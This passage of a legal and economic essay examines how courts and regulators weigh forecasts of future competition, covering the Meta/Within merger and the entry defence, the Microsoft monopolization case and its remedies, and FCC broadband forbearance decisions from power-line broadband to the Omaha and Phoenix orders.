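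The FTC did not appeal, and the companies closed the deal (Cernak, 2023). The agency dismissed its administrative case on 24 February 2023 (Weil, *What the FTC's Loss in the Meta/Within Transaction Means*). In January 2026 Supernatural stopped releasing new workouts and features while Meta was cutting its VR division (Rehfeldt, 2026, *Meta Pulls Plug on Supernatural as AI Takes Priority Over VR Fitness*). Meta set 3 December 2026 as the last day of its version. By then a new company with a team of 15 had taken over the name (Storm, 2026, *Supernatural Reveals New Features, Plans To Launch "Soon" In Early Access*). It released an early version of a new app on 21 October at $20 a month (Bonk, 2026, *Supernatural's VR exercise app has relaunched on Meta VR headsets*).

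None of this shows whether the FTC's forecast was right, since nobody can observe what Meta would have built if it had lost the case. Meta's retreat is consistent with Davila's finding that it wanted a fitness app mainly to support its hardware. The retreat also reflects poorly on the deal, because development of the market's leading product had stopped less than three years after the purchase.

### When the merging firms make the forecast

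Merging firms that rely on the entry defence make the same kind of prediction about a different company. The federal Merger Guidelines have long accepted the defence only if entry would be timely, likely and sufficient. Under the 2023 edition, entry is timely if it replaces the lost competition before the merger does any harm. The 1992 edition generally allowed two years from initial planning to a significant effect on the market. To judge whether entry is likely, the agencies ask why the merger would attract a firm that had no plans to enter before. To be sufficient, entry must at least match the scale and strength of one of the merging firms. A forecast that chatbots will compete with search engines could show that entry is likely, but the entry could still fail to be timely if chatbots won users slowly, or sufficient if they won users only for certain kinds of query.

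The guidelines do not bind judges, and *United States v. Baker Hughes Inc.* (1990) is more favorable to defendants. Tampella, a Finnish company, wanted to buy a French maker of underground drilling rigs from Baker Hughes. The Justice Department argued that defendants who rely on new entry must show that it would be "quick and effective". The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Clarence Thomas, found this standard too strict. He reasoned that if barriers to entry are low, a firm outside the market can restrain prices without ever entering.

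Thomas also described the order of proof that courts still follow. The government first raises a presumption against the merger, usually with figures on market concentration. The merging firms then produce evidence that the figures are misleading. If they do, the government must persuade the judge that harm is probable, a burden it carries throughout the case.

His point about outsiders is the theory of perceived potential competition, used here by the defence. When the government uses the theory, *Marine Bancorporation* requires it to prove that the outsider did in fact restrain the firms in the market. But Baker Hughes and Tampella could rely on low barriers to entry as part of their answer without proving that any particular outsider had affected prices. They could also point to two companies that had recently entered the market and seemed ready to expand.

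The defendants in *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974) made a different kind of forecast. The government had challenged the combination of two Illinois coal producers because of their shares of past production. The Supreme Court held that past production was a poor guide to future competition, because power companies bought most of the coal under long-term contracts. A producer could compete for new contracts only if it had coal it had not already promised to someone, and United Electric, the acquired company, had very little. The decision is often cited as permission to look beyond current market shares. But the Court based its prediction on signed contracts and depleted mines, which already existed, so the decision is much less helpful to a firm whose prediction depends on a product that nobody has launched.

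That was roughly the position of Bazaarvoice, which sold software that lets online shops collect and display customer reviews. In 2012 it bought PowerReviews, its closest competitor. The Justice Department sued, and Bazaarvoice argued that the market was changing quickly and that large technology firms, including Amazon and Google, could easily enter it. In *United States v. Bazaarvoice, Inc.* (2014), Judge William Orrick of the same California court rejected the argument. The firms had the money and skill to enter, but he saw no adequate evidence that they would do so in time to replace the competition PowerReviews had provided. He also applied the ordinary test despite the market's rapid change, and Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews.

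Orrick's reasoning closely resembles Davila's nine years later. Both judges found that a company's resources did not prove it would enter a market. Orrick therefore ruled against a defendant that had argued Amazon would enter the market for review software, and Davila ruled against the government, which had argued Meta would build a fitness app.

### Do courts demand more proof from enforcers?

Justice Byron White, who had written the majority opinion in *Falstaff*, dissented in *Marine Bancorporation*, which the Court decided about three months after *General Dynamics*. He complained that the Court had weakened merger law twice in one term. In *General Dynamics* it had accepted a new version of the defence that the acquired company was failing, and he wrote that the decision in *Marine Bancorporation* "dramatically escalates the burden" of proving a loss of potential competition. He thought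 that the Seattle bank, given the opportunity, "would obviously enter Spokane", since it had seriously negotiated for an acquisition there and two other Seattle banks already operated there.

The two decisions are more consistent than White allowed. In both, the Court preferred facts it could already observe, coal contracts in one and branching laws in the other, to an inference from size or market share. In the bank case, once the government had shown that three groups held 92% of deposits, the Court also required the banks to prove that the market was nevertheless competitive, and it found that they had not.

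In *Meta*, both sides relied on entry into the same market. Davila discounted the FTC's hypothetical entrant, and he treated Meta's evidence of actual entry in much the same way. Meta pointed out that the number of firms offering VR fitness apps had roughly doubled since the lawsuit began. Davila replied that the newcomers had tiny shares and had not made the market significantly less concentrated. He was inclined to reject Meta's argument, although he did not need to decide the point.

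An asymmetry remains. Suppose that a large company, X, has a 55% chance of entering a concentrated market within two years, and that its entry would restore competition. If X buys the leading firm, the government has to prove that X would otherwise have entered, and 55% may not be "noticeably greater" than 50%. Now suppose instead that the two leading firms merge and argue that X will soon enter. The merger does lasting harm only if X stays out, and the chance of that is 45%, so the government cannot show that lasting harm is probable. The government can therefore lose both cases on the same forecast.

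The government loses twice whenever X's chance of entering lies between 50% and the level the government must prove. If "noticeably greater than fifty percent" means 60%, that range is 10 points wide. If "clear proof" means 75%, it is 25 points wide. Under a standard of just over 50%, the range nearly disappears. The asymmetry therefore comes from how far the standard exceeds 50%, not from placing the burden of proof on the government.

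All of these standards also ignore how much is at stake. If X had only a 40% chance of entering but its entry would have saved consumers $1 billion, its purchase of the leading firm would cause an expected loss of $400 million. A court that asks only whether entry is more likely than not would treat that loss as zero. A weak rival with a 60% chance of entering would pass the same test, but the second precondition in *Marine Bancorporation*, that entry must bring significant benefits, addresses that problem. No similar rule covers a powerful rival that is unlikely to enter, a situation that often arises with a young technology.

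The usual argument for the present law is that whoever asks a court to intervene should bear the risk of being wrong. Most mergers do no harm, the government chooses which ones to challenge, and a firm that has done nothing unlawful should not have to prove that its plans are harmless. This is a good reason to let the defendant win when the evidence is evenly balanced, but it does not explain why the government should need much more than even odds. The argument is also weaker when the defendant holds the evidence. Meta knew far better than the FTC what it would do if it could not buy Within, and it had a strong incentive not to write it down. When the merging firms predict that a third company will enter the market, neither side has this inside knowledge.

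Much of this defence no longer applies after a court has found a violation, because the defendant has broken the law. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1961), which concerned du Pont's shareholding in General Motors, the Supreme Court held that once the government has proved its case, courts should resolve all doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. On that view, if a firm breaks the law and then predicts its own decline, as Microsoft did, it should bear the risk that its rivals fail to appear.

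There are still two reasons for caution. A finding that a firm broke the law does not establish how much of its market power came from the breach, so a court can still reject the government's estimate, as Judge Mehta did in the Google case. A remedy can also hurt others who did nothing wrong, such as Mozilla, and they still deserve the benefit of the doubt. Their losses can justify a milder order even when the defendant's forecast of new rivals does not. A judge who relies on both the losses and the forecast should say how much weight each carries, because the losses may be certain while the new rivals are only expected.

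## Microsoft, 1998–2011: a monopolist that said technology would soon displace it

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers (PCs). Microsoft answered that it had no monopoly, because software changes so quickly that a newcomer can overtake any leader. The courts considered this forecast twice, first when they decided whether Microsoft had broken the law and again when they chose a remedy.

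### Why a browser threatened Windows

An operating system such as Windows manages a computer's memory, disks and printers. It also gives software developers thousands of ready-made routines for common jobs, such as drawing a box on the screen. These routines save developers a great deal of work, but programs that rely on them will not run on another operating system until somebody adapts them, which is slow and expensive.

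The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*, which Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson issued in November 1999, explain how this protected Windows. Consumers wanted the operating system with the most programs, and developers wrote first for the system with the most users. Jackson called the resulting obstacle for rivals the "applications barrier to entry". Windows had at least 95% of the market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible chips, and ran more than 70,000 programs. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp. That system reached about 2,500 programs and a tenth of the market, and IBM gave up the attempt in 1996.

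Netscape's Navigator, released in December 1994, was the first widely popular commercial web browser. Five months later, Sun Microsystems announced Java, a programming language with its own library of routines. Both were "middleware", software that runs on top of an operating system and offers developers its own routines. Navigator worked on more than 15 operating systems. If developers could one day write complete programs using only the routines in Navigator and Java, those programs would run on all of these systems, and people would no longer need Windows to use them.

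Middleware also avoided the problem that had defeated IBM, because nobody had to give up Windows to try Navigator. Millions of Windows users installed it to browse the web. Netscape agreed to include Java with every copy, so Java could spread with it. In May 1995 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned colleagues that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system".

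The danger was still remote, since even in 1999 Navigator and Java together offered fewer than 1,000 routines, while Windows 98 offered nearly 10,000. Microsoft acted before knowing whether the gap would close. It bundled its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and forbade PC makers to remove it. It designed its Java tools so that many programs made with them would run only on Windows, and it pressed the chipmaker Intel to stop helping Sun. In 1998 Netscape decided it could no longer afford to keep including up-to-date versions of Java.

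### The rivals Microsoft named

Microsoft named many competitors. In one court filing, which appears in Linux Today's *Partial Microsoft response to written testimony by gov't witness Frederick R. Warren-Boulton*, it listed 17 operating systems, along with "network computers" and "information appliances". Microsoft (1999) added AOL and "the Internet itself". The company's main economic witness, Richard Schmalensee of MIT, argued that market shares meant little in software because "entry is possible from many known and unknown sources", a passage that the Department of Justice quoted in order to attack it. He cited the growth of Linux, a free operating system written largely by volunteers, as evidence that entry was easy, according to Webster (1999), in *Summary of Written Testimony of Microsoft Witness Professor Richard L.Schmalensee*.

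The government's economist, Franklin Fisher, called the idea that Linux might take Microsoft's market "a joke" (Webster (1999), *Economic experts duel at Microsoft trial*). When Schmalensee testified again in June, he said he thought Linux was a long-term constraint on Microsoft, but conceded that Windows was "at present" the only viable choice for a large PC maker choosing a single system (The Register (1999), *Linux, open source baffles MS witness*).

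Jackson accepted much of Microsoft's account of the industry. He agreed that a software leader often falls to a technology that makes its whole category obsolete, and that the internet might eventually do this to the PC operating system. But he found that none of the candidates was close:

- Most people who bought handheld devices would use them in addition to a PC.
- Network computers, cheap machines that rely on a distant server, had few buyers, partly because ordinary PCs had become so cheap.
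- Websites might one day host full office programs, but for at least the next few years nearly everyone would reach them through a Windows PC.
- Linux had between 10 and 15 million users, but most of them ran it on servers.
- Middleware would need several years to weaken the applications barrier.

He also explained why a distant threat does little to protect customers. A monopolist can charge high prices today and cut them when the new technology gets close, or it can use its power to delay the technology. Microsoft's pricing fitted this explanation. The company set the price of Windows 98 without considering what rival systems cost. An internal study found it could have charged $49 for an upgrade, but Microsoft chose $89, the price that would bring in the most revenue, according to the study.

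In an August 1995 e-mail quoted by the Department of Justice, Microsoft employee Chris Jones wrote, "We can never be displaced by a full frontal assault." He worried instead about companies that would exploit gaps in Microsoft's strategy, including Netscape and Sun. Microsoft therefore had some reason to call its position fragile. But the threat came from the companies it was trying to exclude, so that fragility was a poor reason for regulators and courts to leave Microsoft alone.

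### How the appeals court protected nascent competitors

In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), seven judges of the D.C. Circuit upheld Jackson's central finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. They noted that more than six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and acknowledged that innovation may make a firm's dominance temporary. But they reasoned that only threats likely to arrive fairly soon can limit a monopolist's power today, so Jackson had been right to look at the short run even if software was uniquely changeable in the long run.

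Microsoft argued that the government was contradicting itself by leaving Navigator and Java out of the market because they were not substitutes for Windows, then accusing Microsoft of preserving its monopoly by suppressing them. Jackson had even found insufficient evidence that they would already have produced real competition if Microsoft had left them alone. The judges saw no contradiction, because the law against monopolization protects more than the rivals that customers could switch to today. Letting a monopolist crush unproven competitors at will would defeat the law's purpose, especially where technology changes fast.

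They therefore asked two questions about causation:

1. Is excluding nascent threats the type of conduct that is reasonably capable of contributing significantly to a firm's continued monopoly power?
2. Were Navigator and Java reasonably seen as nascent threats when Microsoft acted against them?

The government did not have to prove that either product would have succeeded. The court called this test "rather edentulous", meaning toothless, but adopted it because nobody can reconstruct how a technology would have developed without the interference, and because a stricter test would encourage monopolists to attack rivals earlier, before anyone could prove their promise. The court could easily find that the products were potential threats to Windows, because Microsoft's own lawyer had told the judges that a company like Netscape could become "a potentially lethal competitor to Windows" within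 about a year of its founding.

This standard is far easier for the government to meet than the one in *Meta*, where the FTC had to show that entry was noticeably more likely than not. Meta's purchase of Within was harmful only if Meta would otherwise have entered the market. In *Microsoft*, the government had already proved that restrictions on PC makers and developers shut rivals out, whatever became of those rivals later, and Microsoft had failed to justify most of the restrictions. A court that already has evidence of exclusion can reasonably accept more doubt about what the excluded firm would have achieved.

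The judges were less lenient with another of the government's forecasts. They reversed Jackson's finding that Microsoft had also tried to monopolize browsers, because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown that barriers to entry would protect a firm that dominated it. Jackson had described only what Microsoft "could have" done to create such barriers.

### Why a breakup needs stronger proof

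In June 2000 Jackson had ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and the other with the rest of its products, including Internet Explorer and Office. He held one hearing on the remedy but refused to hear witnesses, because he considered testimony about the future unreliable and cross-examination of little use in testing it. Microsoft had offered 23 witnesses, including Schmalensee, who would have testified that the split would triple the price of Windows.

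The D.C. Circuit cancelled the order. It held that a disputed prediction is a question of fact like any other, so a judge has to hear evidence on it. It also found Jackson's four paragraphs of reasons inadequate, and it had already rejected or sent back two of the three violations on which he based the order. Because Jackson had given secret interviews to reporters during the case, the court assigned the remedy to a different judge.

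That judge would also have to apply the stricter causal test for structural remedies. The appeals court had only inferred a link between Microsoft's illegal conduct and its dominance. That was enough for an order to stop the conduct, but it might not justify a breakup, which aims to end the monopoly. The court also compared Microsoft to United Shoe and doubted that a company that had grown as a single organization would be easy to divide.

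Suppose, to use an invented figure, that Navigator and Java had a 10% chance of opening the market to competition. Suppressing them was still harmful, and a ban on suppressing similar products would burden an honest competitor little. But there was a 90% chance that Microsoft would have kept its monopoly even if it hadn't suppressed them. In that case, a breakup would impose large costs to end a monopoly that the illegal conduct had not preserved.

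The weakness of this approach is that it favours a monopolist that attacks early. The younger a rival is when it fails, the harder it is to show that it would have succeeded, and so the safer the monopolist is from a breakup. The court had given exactly this reason for its lenient test of liability. Eighteen scholars drew the opposite lesson in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Law & Economics Scholars Amicus to US District Court*, a brief in the Google search case. They argued that when a court has merely inferred the harm, it should demand more proof before imposing a remedy, since otherwise it cannot know whether the benefits exceed the costs. (Judge Mehta applied the stricter standard when he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, as Hammer, in *Behavioral Antitrust Realism*, describes.)

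The scholars are right about breakups, whose costs are large and hard to reverse. Their argument is less convincing against behavioural remedies meant to give new rivals the opportunity that the illegal conduct took away. A judge can order a monopolist to open its distribution channels or share technical information without deciding that Netscape would have won.

### The settlement and its end

No court held the new hearing on a breakup. The Justice Department settled with Microsoft, and a final judgment took effect in 2002. The department's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) describes the judgment's purpose as restoring "the potential for competition" from middleware. The judgment protected the development and distribution of rival browsers, media players and messaging programs, and required Microsoft to give other companies technical information so that their products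 could work with its own. A committee of technical experts helped enforce it.

Some provisions of the judgment expired in November 2007. Microsoft agreed to two extensions of the provisions on technical information, and the judgment ended on 12 May 2011. More than 400 Microsoft employees worked on the documentation required for compliance, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft antitrust deal set to expire* (2011).

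### Was Microsoft right about its own decline?

Microsoft was right that new technology would make Windows less important, but wrong that rivals would threaten it on the PC. When the judgment expired, Windows still ran on about 90% of personal computers, according to Bert Foer of the American Antitrust Institute, quoted by the law firm Wells Drew. OS/2, BeOS and network computers never became serious substitutes. Non-PC devices and the internet did make Windows less important, as smartphones and websites took over tasks that had once required a PC program. Apple and Linux also mattered, but mainly through phones, since Google built Android on Linux. Microsoft's partial success is weak evidence of foresight, because its list of rivals was so broad, including the entire internet, that at least one was almost certain to succeed.

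The forecast was also much too early to justify holding back. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, eight years after the trial. In the earlier worked example, waiting more than two and a half years was not justified, even if the technology was certain to arrive. The figures for Microsoft would be different, but eight years is a long time to tolerate a monopoly. Jackson's forecast that Windows would face no real substitute for several years was accurate.

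One reading of these events is that new technology, more than the decree, weakened Microsoft's position. Phones had their own operating systems and sellers, so Microsoft's contracts with PC makers could do little to keep them out. Foer called the remedy "a slap on the wrist". A powerful decree would probably have shown its effects first in PC operating systems, the market at the centre of the case, but that market barely changed and Windows remained dominant.

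The other reading is that the case gave newcomers room. Web companies had to reach most of their customers through Windows, and Microsoft had already attacked software that made Windows less necessary. The Department of Justice said in 2011 that the judgment had helped create the conditions in which cloud computing and mobile devices could develop. In a 2007 review, it had pointed to stronger competition from the browsers Firefox, Opera and Safari. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires* (2011) notes that Firefox was built mostly on code left over from Netscape. The technology that Microsoft had attacked therefore eventually returned to compete with it. A Microsoft spokesperson told the magazine that the experience had "changed" the company.

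Neither side's statements are strong evidence, because the department was judging its own work and Microsoft, which was leaving court supervision, had an incentive to say it had changed. The case for the decree is more plausible for browsers and web services, which depended on Windows to reach users, than for phones, which depended on it far less.

Microsoft's internal records from 2001 to 2011 would provide better evidence. If managers proposed blocking Firefox or Google's services and dropped the idea because of the decree, the case made a difference. If they never considered it, or tried and failed for technical reasons, technological change mattered more. The decree's partial expiry in 2007 offers another test. If Microsoft had resumed its old restrictions once it was free to, and rival browsers had then lost ground, that would suggest the expired provisions had been protecting them.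 A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because by then Firefox was established and Microsoft knew the department could sue again.

Microsoft's later decline cannot show that the government should have held back. The forecast was that new technology would overtake Windows even if nobody restrained Microsoft. That forecast cannot be tested, because the government sued before most of that technology arrived.

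## US broadband, 2002–2012: deregulating for rivals that were expected to arrive

The courts in the Microsoft case declined to rely on a monopolist's prediction of its own decline, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and cable companies, acted on its own forecast about broadband. In the early 2000s, most American homes that could get broadband had a choice of at most two providers: the telephone company, which sold DSL (digital subscriber line) service over its copper wires, and the cable television company. The FCC expected other technologies to join them, and it relied partly on that expectation when it released telephone companies from rules that had made them share their networks.

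### A legal duty to hold back

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to open local telephone monopolies to competition. New companies could not afford to duplicate a whole local network, so the Act required each incumbent to rent them parts of its network, such as the loop, the line from the exchange to the customer. This requirement is called unbundling. The Bell companies, the regional firms that emerged from the breakup of AT&T, accepted a separate unbundling duty in return for permission to sell long-distance calls.

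Congress expected competition to make some of these rules unnecessary, so it added section 10 to the Communications Act. The text is in the U.S. Code's *Competition in provision of telecommunications service*. The FCC "shall forbear" from applying a rule, or a provision of the Act itself, to a telecommunications carrier or service if it determines that:

1. enforcement is not necessary to keep charges and practices just, reasonable and free of unreasonable discrimination;
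2. consumers do not need the rule for their protection; and
3. holding back is compatible with the public interest.

When assessing the public interest condition, the FCC must consider whether forbearance will promote competition. It can refuse a petition if any of the three conditions fails. It also cannot lift the main unbundling duties until it determines that they have been "fully implemented".

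Most regulators can hold back by doing nothing, but under section 10 the FCC's inaction can remove an existing rule. If a carrier petitions for forbearance and the FCC does not deny the petition within a year (or a year and 90 days if it extends the deadline), the law treats the petition as granted. In 2009 the FCC decided that the carrier must prove its case, which makes poorly supported petitions easier to deny but does not give the agency more time.

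None of the conditions mentions future technology, but an official deciding whether a rule is "necessary" will naturally ask what would happen without it. Section 706 of the 1996 Act also encourages a long view by telling the FCC to promote broadband and listing forbearance among the methods. The FCC concluded that it could accept somewhat less competition now in exchange for more investment and more competition later.

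### The forecast of a third pipe

In 2002 the FCC classified internet access over cable as an "information service", which left cable companies free of the network-sharing rules that applied to telephone companies. In 2003 it exempted most of the telephone companies' new fibre lines from the general unbundling rules. The telephone companies wanted further relief, and a promising new technology strengthened their case.

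Broadband over power lines sends data as a high-frequency signal along the wires that deliver electricity, and customers connect by plugging an adaptor into a wall socket. It was attractive because those wires already reached almost every home in the country. When the FCC opened an inquiry into the technology in 2003, its chairman, Michael Powell, wrote in *Separate Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* that it could become a "ubiquitous third broadband pipe to the home". Companies were then testing it in a dozen states.

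In October 2004 the FCC adopted rules for broadband over power lines, and its members became more confident. *Joint Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell and Commissioner Kathleen Q. Abernathy* said that a "third universal broadband connection" would mean "strong, healthy competition", and urged regulators to show restraint. Two other commissioners were just as keen on the technology but had a lower opinion of the existing market. *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein* expressed hope for "badly needed competition", and *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* described "a market desperate for more competition". If Adelstein and Copps were right about the market, the new technology was a reason to encourage power-line companies, but not yet a reason to relax the rules for telephone companies.

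The FCC did both. Also in 2004, it used section 10 to release the Bell companies from their separate duty to unbundle new fibre lines. It reasoned that the broadband market was still emerging, that cable companies already served most customers, and that competitors could build their own fibre or rent old copper lines. It also cited the further competition it expected from fixed wireless, satellite and power lines.

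In August 2005 the FCC went further, by reclassifying a service rather than acting under section 10. *Appropriate Framework for Broadband Access to the Internet over Wireline Facilities* (2005) ended the rule that telephone companies had to offer the transmission part of their broadband service separately for independent internet providers to use, though existing arrangements had to continue for another year. The FCC justified this "lighter regulatory touch" by pointing to "several emerging platforms", and in a footnote it counted power-line companies among the competitors. But in its press release, the FCC described internet service as already available from "multiple broadband pipelines", including power lines, and so presented a forecast as a description of the market.

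Besides power lines, the FCC's argument relied on cable, which had about 60% of the broadband market. In March 2004 the D.C. Circuit had upheld the FCC's earlier decision on fibre, reasoning that customers could still choose between cable and telephone companies even if every firm that rented lines disappeared. EarthLink, an internet provider that reached its customers over other companies' lines, complained that the FCC now treated two sellers as vigorous competition. Cable could not answer that objection, because without the expected newcomers the FCC would have had to defend a market of two. In *EarthLink, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Brown (2006) replied that the FCC had not relied on cable's share alone, and accepted its view that actual and potential rivals together influenced what companies did.

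### What happened to the third pipe

The FCC counted roughly 5,000 power-line connections at the end of 2005, when cable and DSL together had more than 40 million. Three years later it still counted roughly 5,000, while cable and DSL had grown to about 70 million. Manassas, Virginia, one of the first cities to offer the service to all its residents, had only about 500 customers when it decided to close the network in 2010.

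Broadband over power lines worked, but it was a poor way to sell internet access. Power lines have no shielding, so the signals leaked out as radio noise, and amateur radio operators complained of interference. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit sent part of the interference rules back to the FCC, which had withheld parts of the staff studies behind them. The signals also faded quickly and passed poorly through transformers, so companies had to install repeaters and bypass equipment. An American transformer usually serves only a few homes, compared with a hundred or more in much of Europe, so there were few customers to share the cost of each bypass. Meanwhile, cable and telephone companies kept increasing their speeds.

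Electricity companies also found a better use for the equipment. Current Communications, which had raised money from Google and Goldman Sachs in 2005, sold its Dallas network in 2008 to the local electricity distributor, which wanted it to monitor the grid. Powell had predicted this use too, and was right about it. The broadband forecast failed at the switching stage because hardly anyone bought the product, even though it was available and well-informed investors had backed it.

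Other technologies did arrive, but a real substitute for cable came much later. Mobile companies began to offer broadband speeds in a few cities in 2003 and much faster fourth-generation service from 2010, but most households bought mobile service in addition to a home connection. Verizon began selling home internet over its fifth-generation mobile network in 2018, and T-Mobile offered a similar service nationally from 2021. By the end of 2024, the two had about 11 million home internet customers. SpaceX opened its Starlink satellite service to the public in late 2020.

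In 2004 the FCC had named fixed wireless and satellite among the future rivals, so its list proved partly right some 15 years later. But like Microsoft's list of competitors, it was too broad to be good evidence of foresight. And one of the two largest sellers of fixed wireless was Verizon, a telephone company that had received the relief.

The forecast that deregulation would encourage fibre did better. Verizon started selling its fibre service, FiOS, in 2004 and had about 4 million FiOS internet customers by the end of 2010. This is weak evidence that forbearance caused the investment, because nobody can observe how much fibre Verizon would have built if it had been required to share it. It is still a better defence of the FCC's policy than the power-line forecast. But fibre from the telephone company improved one of the two existing networks and did not add a third.

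### Omaha: three predictions about life after the rules

Qwest was the main local telephone company in much of the western United States. In 2004 it asked the FCC to lift its unbundling duties in Omaha, Nebraska, where it was losing residential customers to the cable company Cox. This dispute and the ones that followed were mainly about telephone service, but they raised the same question of how much weight a regulator should give to competition that does not yet exist.

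In September 2005 the FCC granted much of the request in nine of Omaha's 24 wire centres, the exchange areas into which a telephone network is divided. Cox's network could reach at least 75% of customers' locations in each. The FCC (2005) gave competitors that rented Qwest's lines there six months to make other arrangements.

Critics warned that the decision would leave Omaha with only two telephone companies. The FCC answered with three predictions. It reconsidered them five years later, when Qwest wanted similar relief in Phoenix, Arizona. The FCC's *Petition of Qwest Corporation for Forbearance Pursuant to 47 U.S.C. § 160(c)* (2010), known as the Phoenix order, concludes that none had come true.

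The FCC had predicted that Qwest would keep renting lines to competitors at competitive prices, because Qwest would rather earn wholesale revenue than lose customers to Cox. But Qwest made just one new wholesale offer to McLeodUSA, the only other competitor of significant size, and McLeodUSA called the terms unreasonable. McLeodUSA then withdrew most of its staff from Omaha and stopped selling to households and nearly all businesses. Another company, Integra, abandoned its plans to enter the city.

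The FCC had also expected competitors to rely on their remaining legal rights to use Qwest's network. This contradicted its reasoning in another proceeding earlier in 2005, when it refused to treat such alternatives as a general substitute for unbundled lines, partly because their prices did not have to reflect cost.

Finally, the FCC had predicted that Cox and other companies would invest more in the nine areas. By 2010 it knew of no significant new networks there from companies other than the incumbents. It now saw no reason to think that a newcomer could profitably build a network from nothing just because a cable company could profitably upgrade one it already owned.

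The evidence from Omaha was weaker than these conclusions suggest. Much of it came from Qwest's competitors, one of which, McLeodUSA, was asking the FCC to change the Omaha decision. The FCC did not compare prices before and after the decision, and it expressly declined to estimate how much competition remained in the city. Qwest noted that AT&T served about 48,000 business lines in Nebraska over its own facilities, but Qwest could not show how many were in Omaha.

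The FCC's economic argument was stronger. Qwest was the only company selling wholesale access, and it competed for households and businesses with the companies that bought that access. It therefore had good reason to charge those companies high prices or drive them out of the market. The FCC could have recognised this in 2005 without forecasting any new technology.

The FCC also changed its mind about markets with two sellers. In 2003 Powell cited mobile telephones as proof that several companies with their own networks would bring down prices. In the Phoenix order, the FCC used the same industry to show why two companies are too few. While each area had only two mobile companies, prices stayed high, and two studies found them above competitive levels. Prices fell sharply once new companies entered in the mid-1990s.

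### Verizon and Phoenix: how to stop relying on a forecast

Before the FCC reached these conclusions, it had tried to become stricter without explaining why. In September 2006 Verizon asked for relief from unbundling in Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Providence and Virginia Beach. The FCC refused on 5 December 2007, the last day before the petitions would have been granted automatically. Its main reason was that Verizon still had too large a share of retail customers.

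Chief Judge Sentelle (2009), in *Verizon Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission*, sent the refusal back to the FCC. In Omaha and later Anchorage, Alaska, the FCC had counted potential as well as actual competition, but in Verizon's case it counted only competitors that had already succeeded. It also held the lack of other wholesale suppliers against Verizon, although it had granted relief in Omaha and Anchorage despite the same lack. Sentelle accepted that it might be reasonable to consider only actual competition, but faulted the FCC for changing its approach without saying so.

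The FCC had meanwhile refused similar petitions from Qwest for Denver, Minneapolis-St. Paul, Phoenix and Seattle. Kevin Martin, by then the chairman, said Qwest had not provided enough evidence, while Copps argued that Congress had wanted "more than just a cable-telephone duopoly", according to Benton's *FCC denies Qwest forbearance*. For example, the FCC wanted local figures on people who had given up their landlines for mobile phones, and Qwest had supplied mostly national ones.

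Qwest returned in March 2009 with a survey in which 25% of Phoenix households said they relied entirely on mobile phones. The FCC refused again in June 2010 because it had adopted a new test based on market power. It would define each market, examine the companies' shares, and ask whether new entry would be timely, likely and sufficient, as in merger law. Under this test, Qwest had to show not only that people had dropped their landlines but that mobile service kept landline prices down, for instance by proving that customers would switch if the price of a landline rose.

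The Tenth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Qwest Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2012). The judges accused the FCC of "goalpost-moving", because Qwest had supplied the data the agency asked for and then learned that it needed something else. But the FCC had warned in April 2010 that it might change the test, and this time it gave its reasons. The judges also held that the FCC could treat its failed predictions about Omaha as grounds for caution. They said the record showed that competition in Omaha had decreased, which went further than the FCC's own findings. The agency had found that its predictions had not come true, but it had not measured competition in the city.

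Qwest's argument about mobile phones looks better in hindsight than the power-line forecast. By the end of 2016, more than half of American households had a mobile phone and no landline. The FCC's refusal was still defensible, because mobile service can replace a landline for the households that switch, but those that keep one may have no good alternative, and they are the people price rules protect. The FCC left the question open for a later petitioner with better evidence, and it lifted many of the remaining unbundling rules in 2019 and 2020.

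### How courts review an agency's forecast

Judges seldom ask whether an agency's prediction is correct, and the Supreme Court has let the FCC both adopt and repeal a rule on uncertain forecasts. In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the Court upheld a rule that barred newspapers from acquiring broadcast stations in their own communities. The FCC expected separate ownership to produce more diverse views but had little evidence that it would. The Court held that such a forecast does not need complete factual support, because the agency has to draw on its expertise. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), a unanimous Court upheld the FCC's repeal of that rule, which came 42 years after its adoption. The agency had predicted that repeal was unlikely to reduce ownership of stations by women and minorities. Its data were poor, but nobody had offered better, and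 the Court saw no general duty to commission new studies.

The D.C. Circuit took the same approach to broadband in 2006. Brown wrote that predictions within an agency's expertise deserve "particularly deferential review, as long as they are reasonable", and she found that the FCC's expertise covered the forecast of new technologies. She did not examine how many customers the power-line companies had. But courts do not always defer. Brown noted that the Sixth Circuit had refused in 1995 to accept an FCC prediction about competition in the cellular market.

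An agency still has to explain its decision when the future is uncertain. In *State Farm* (1983), the federal road safety agency had cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to install belts that people could detach, and the agency was no longer sure that these would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that "substantial uncertainty" was not enough to justify the decision. The agency had not explained why the uncertain evidence favoured repeal or considered requiring airbags alone. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes its policy does not normally have to prove that the new one is better. But it must give a fuller explanation if it relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings, which is why the Omaha evidence mattered in Phoenix.

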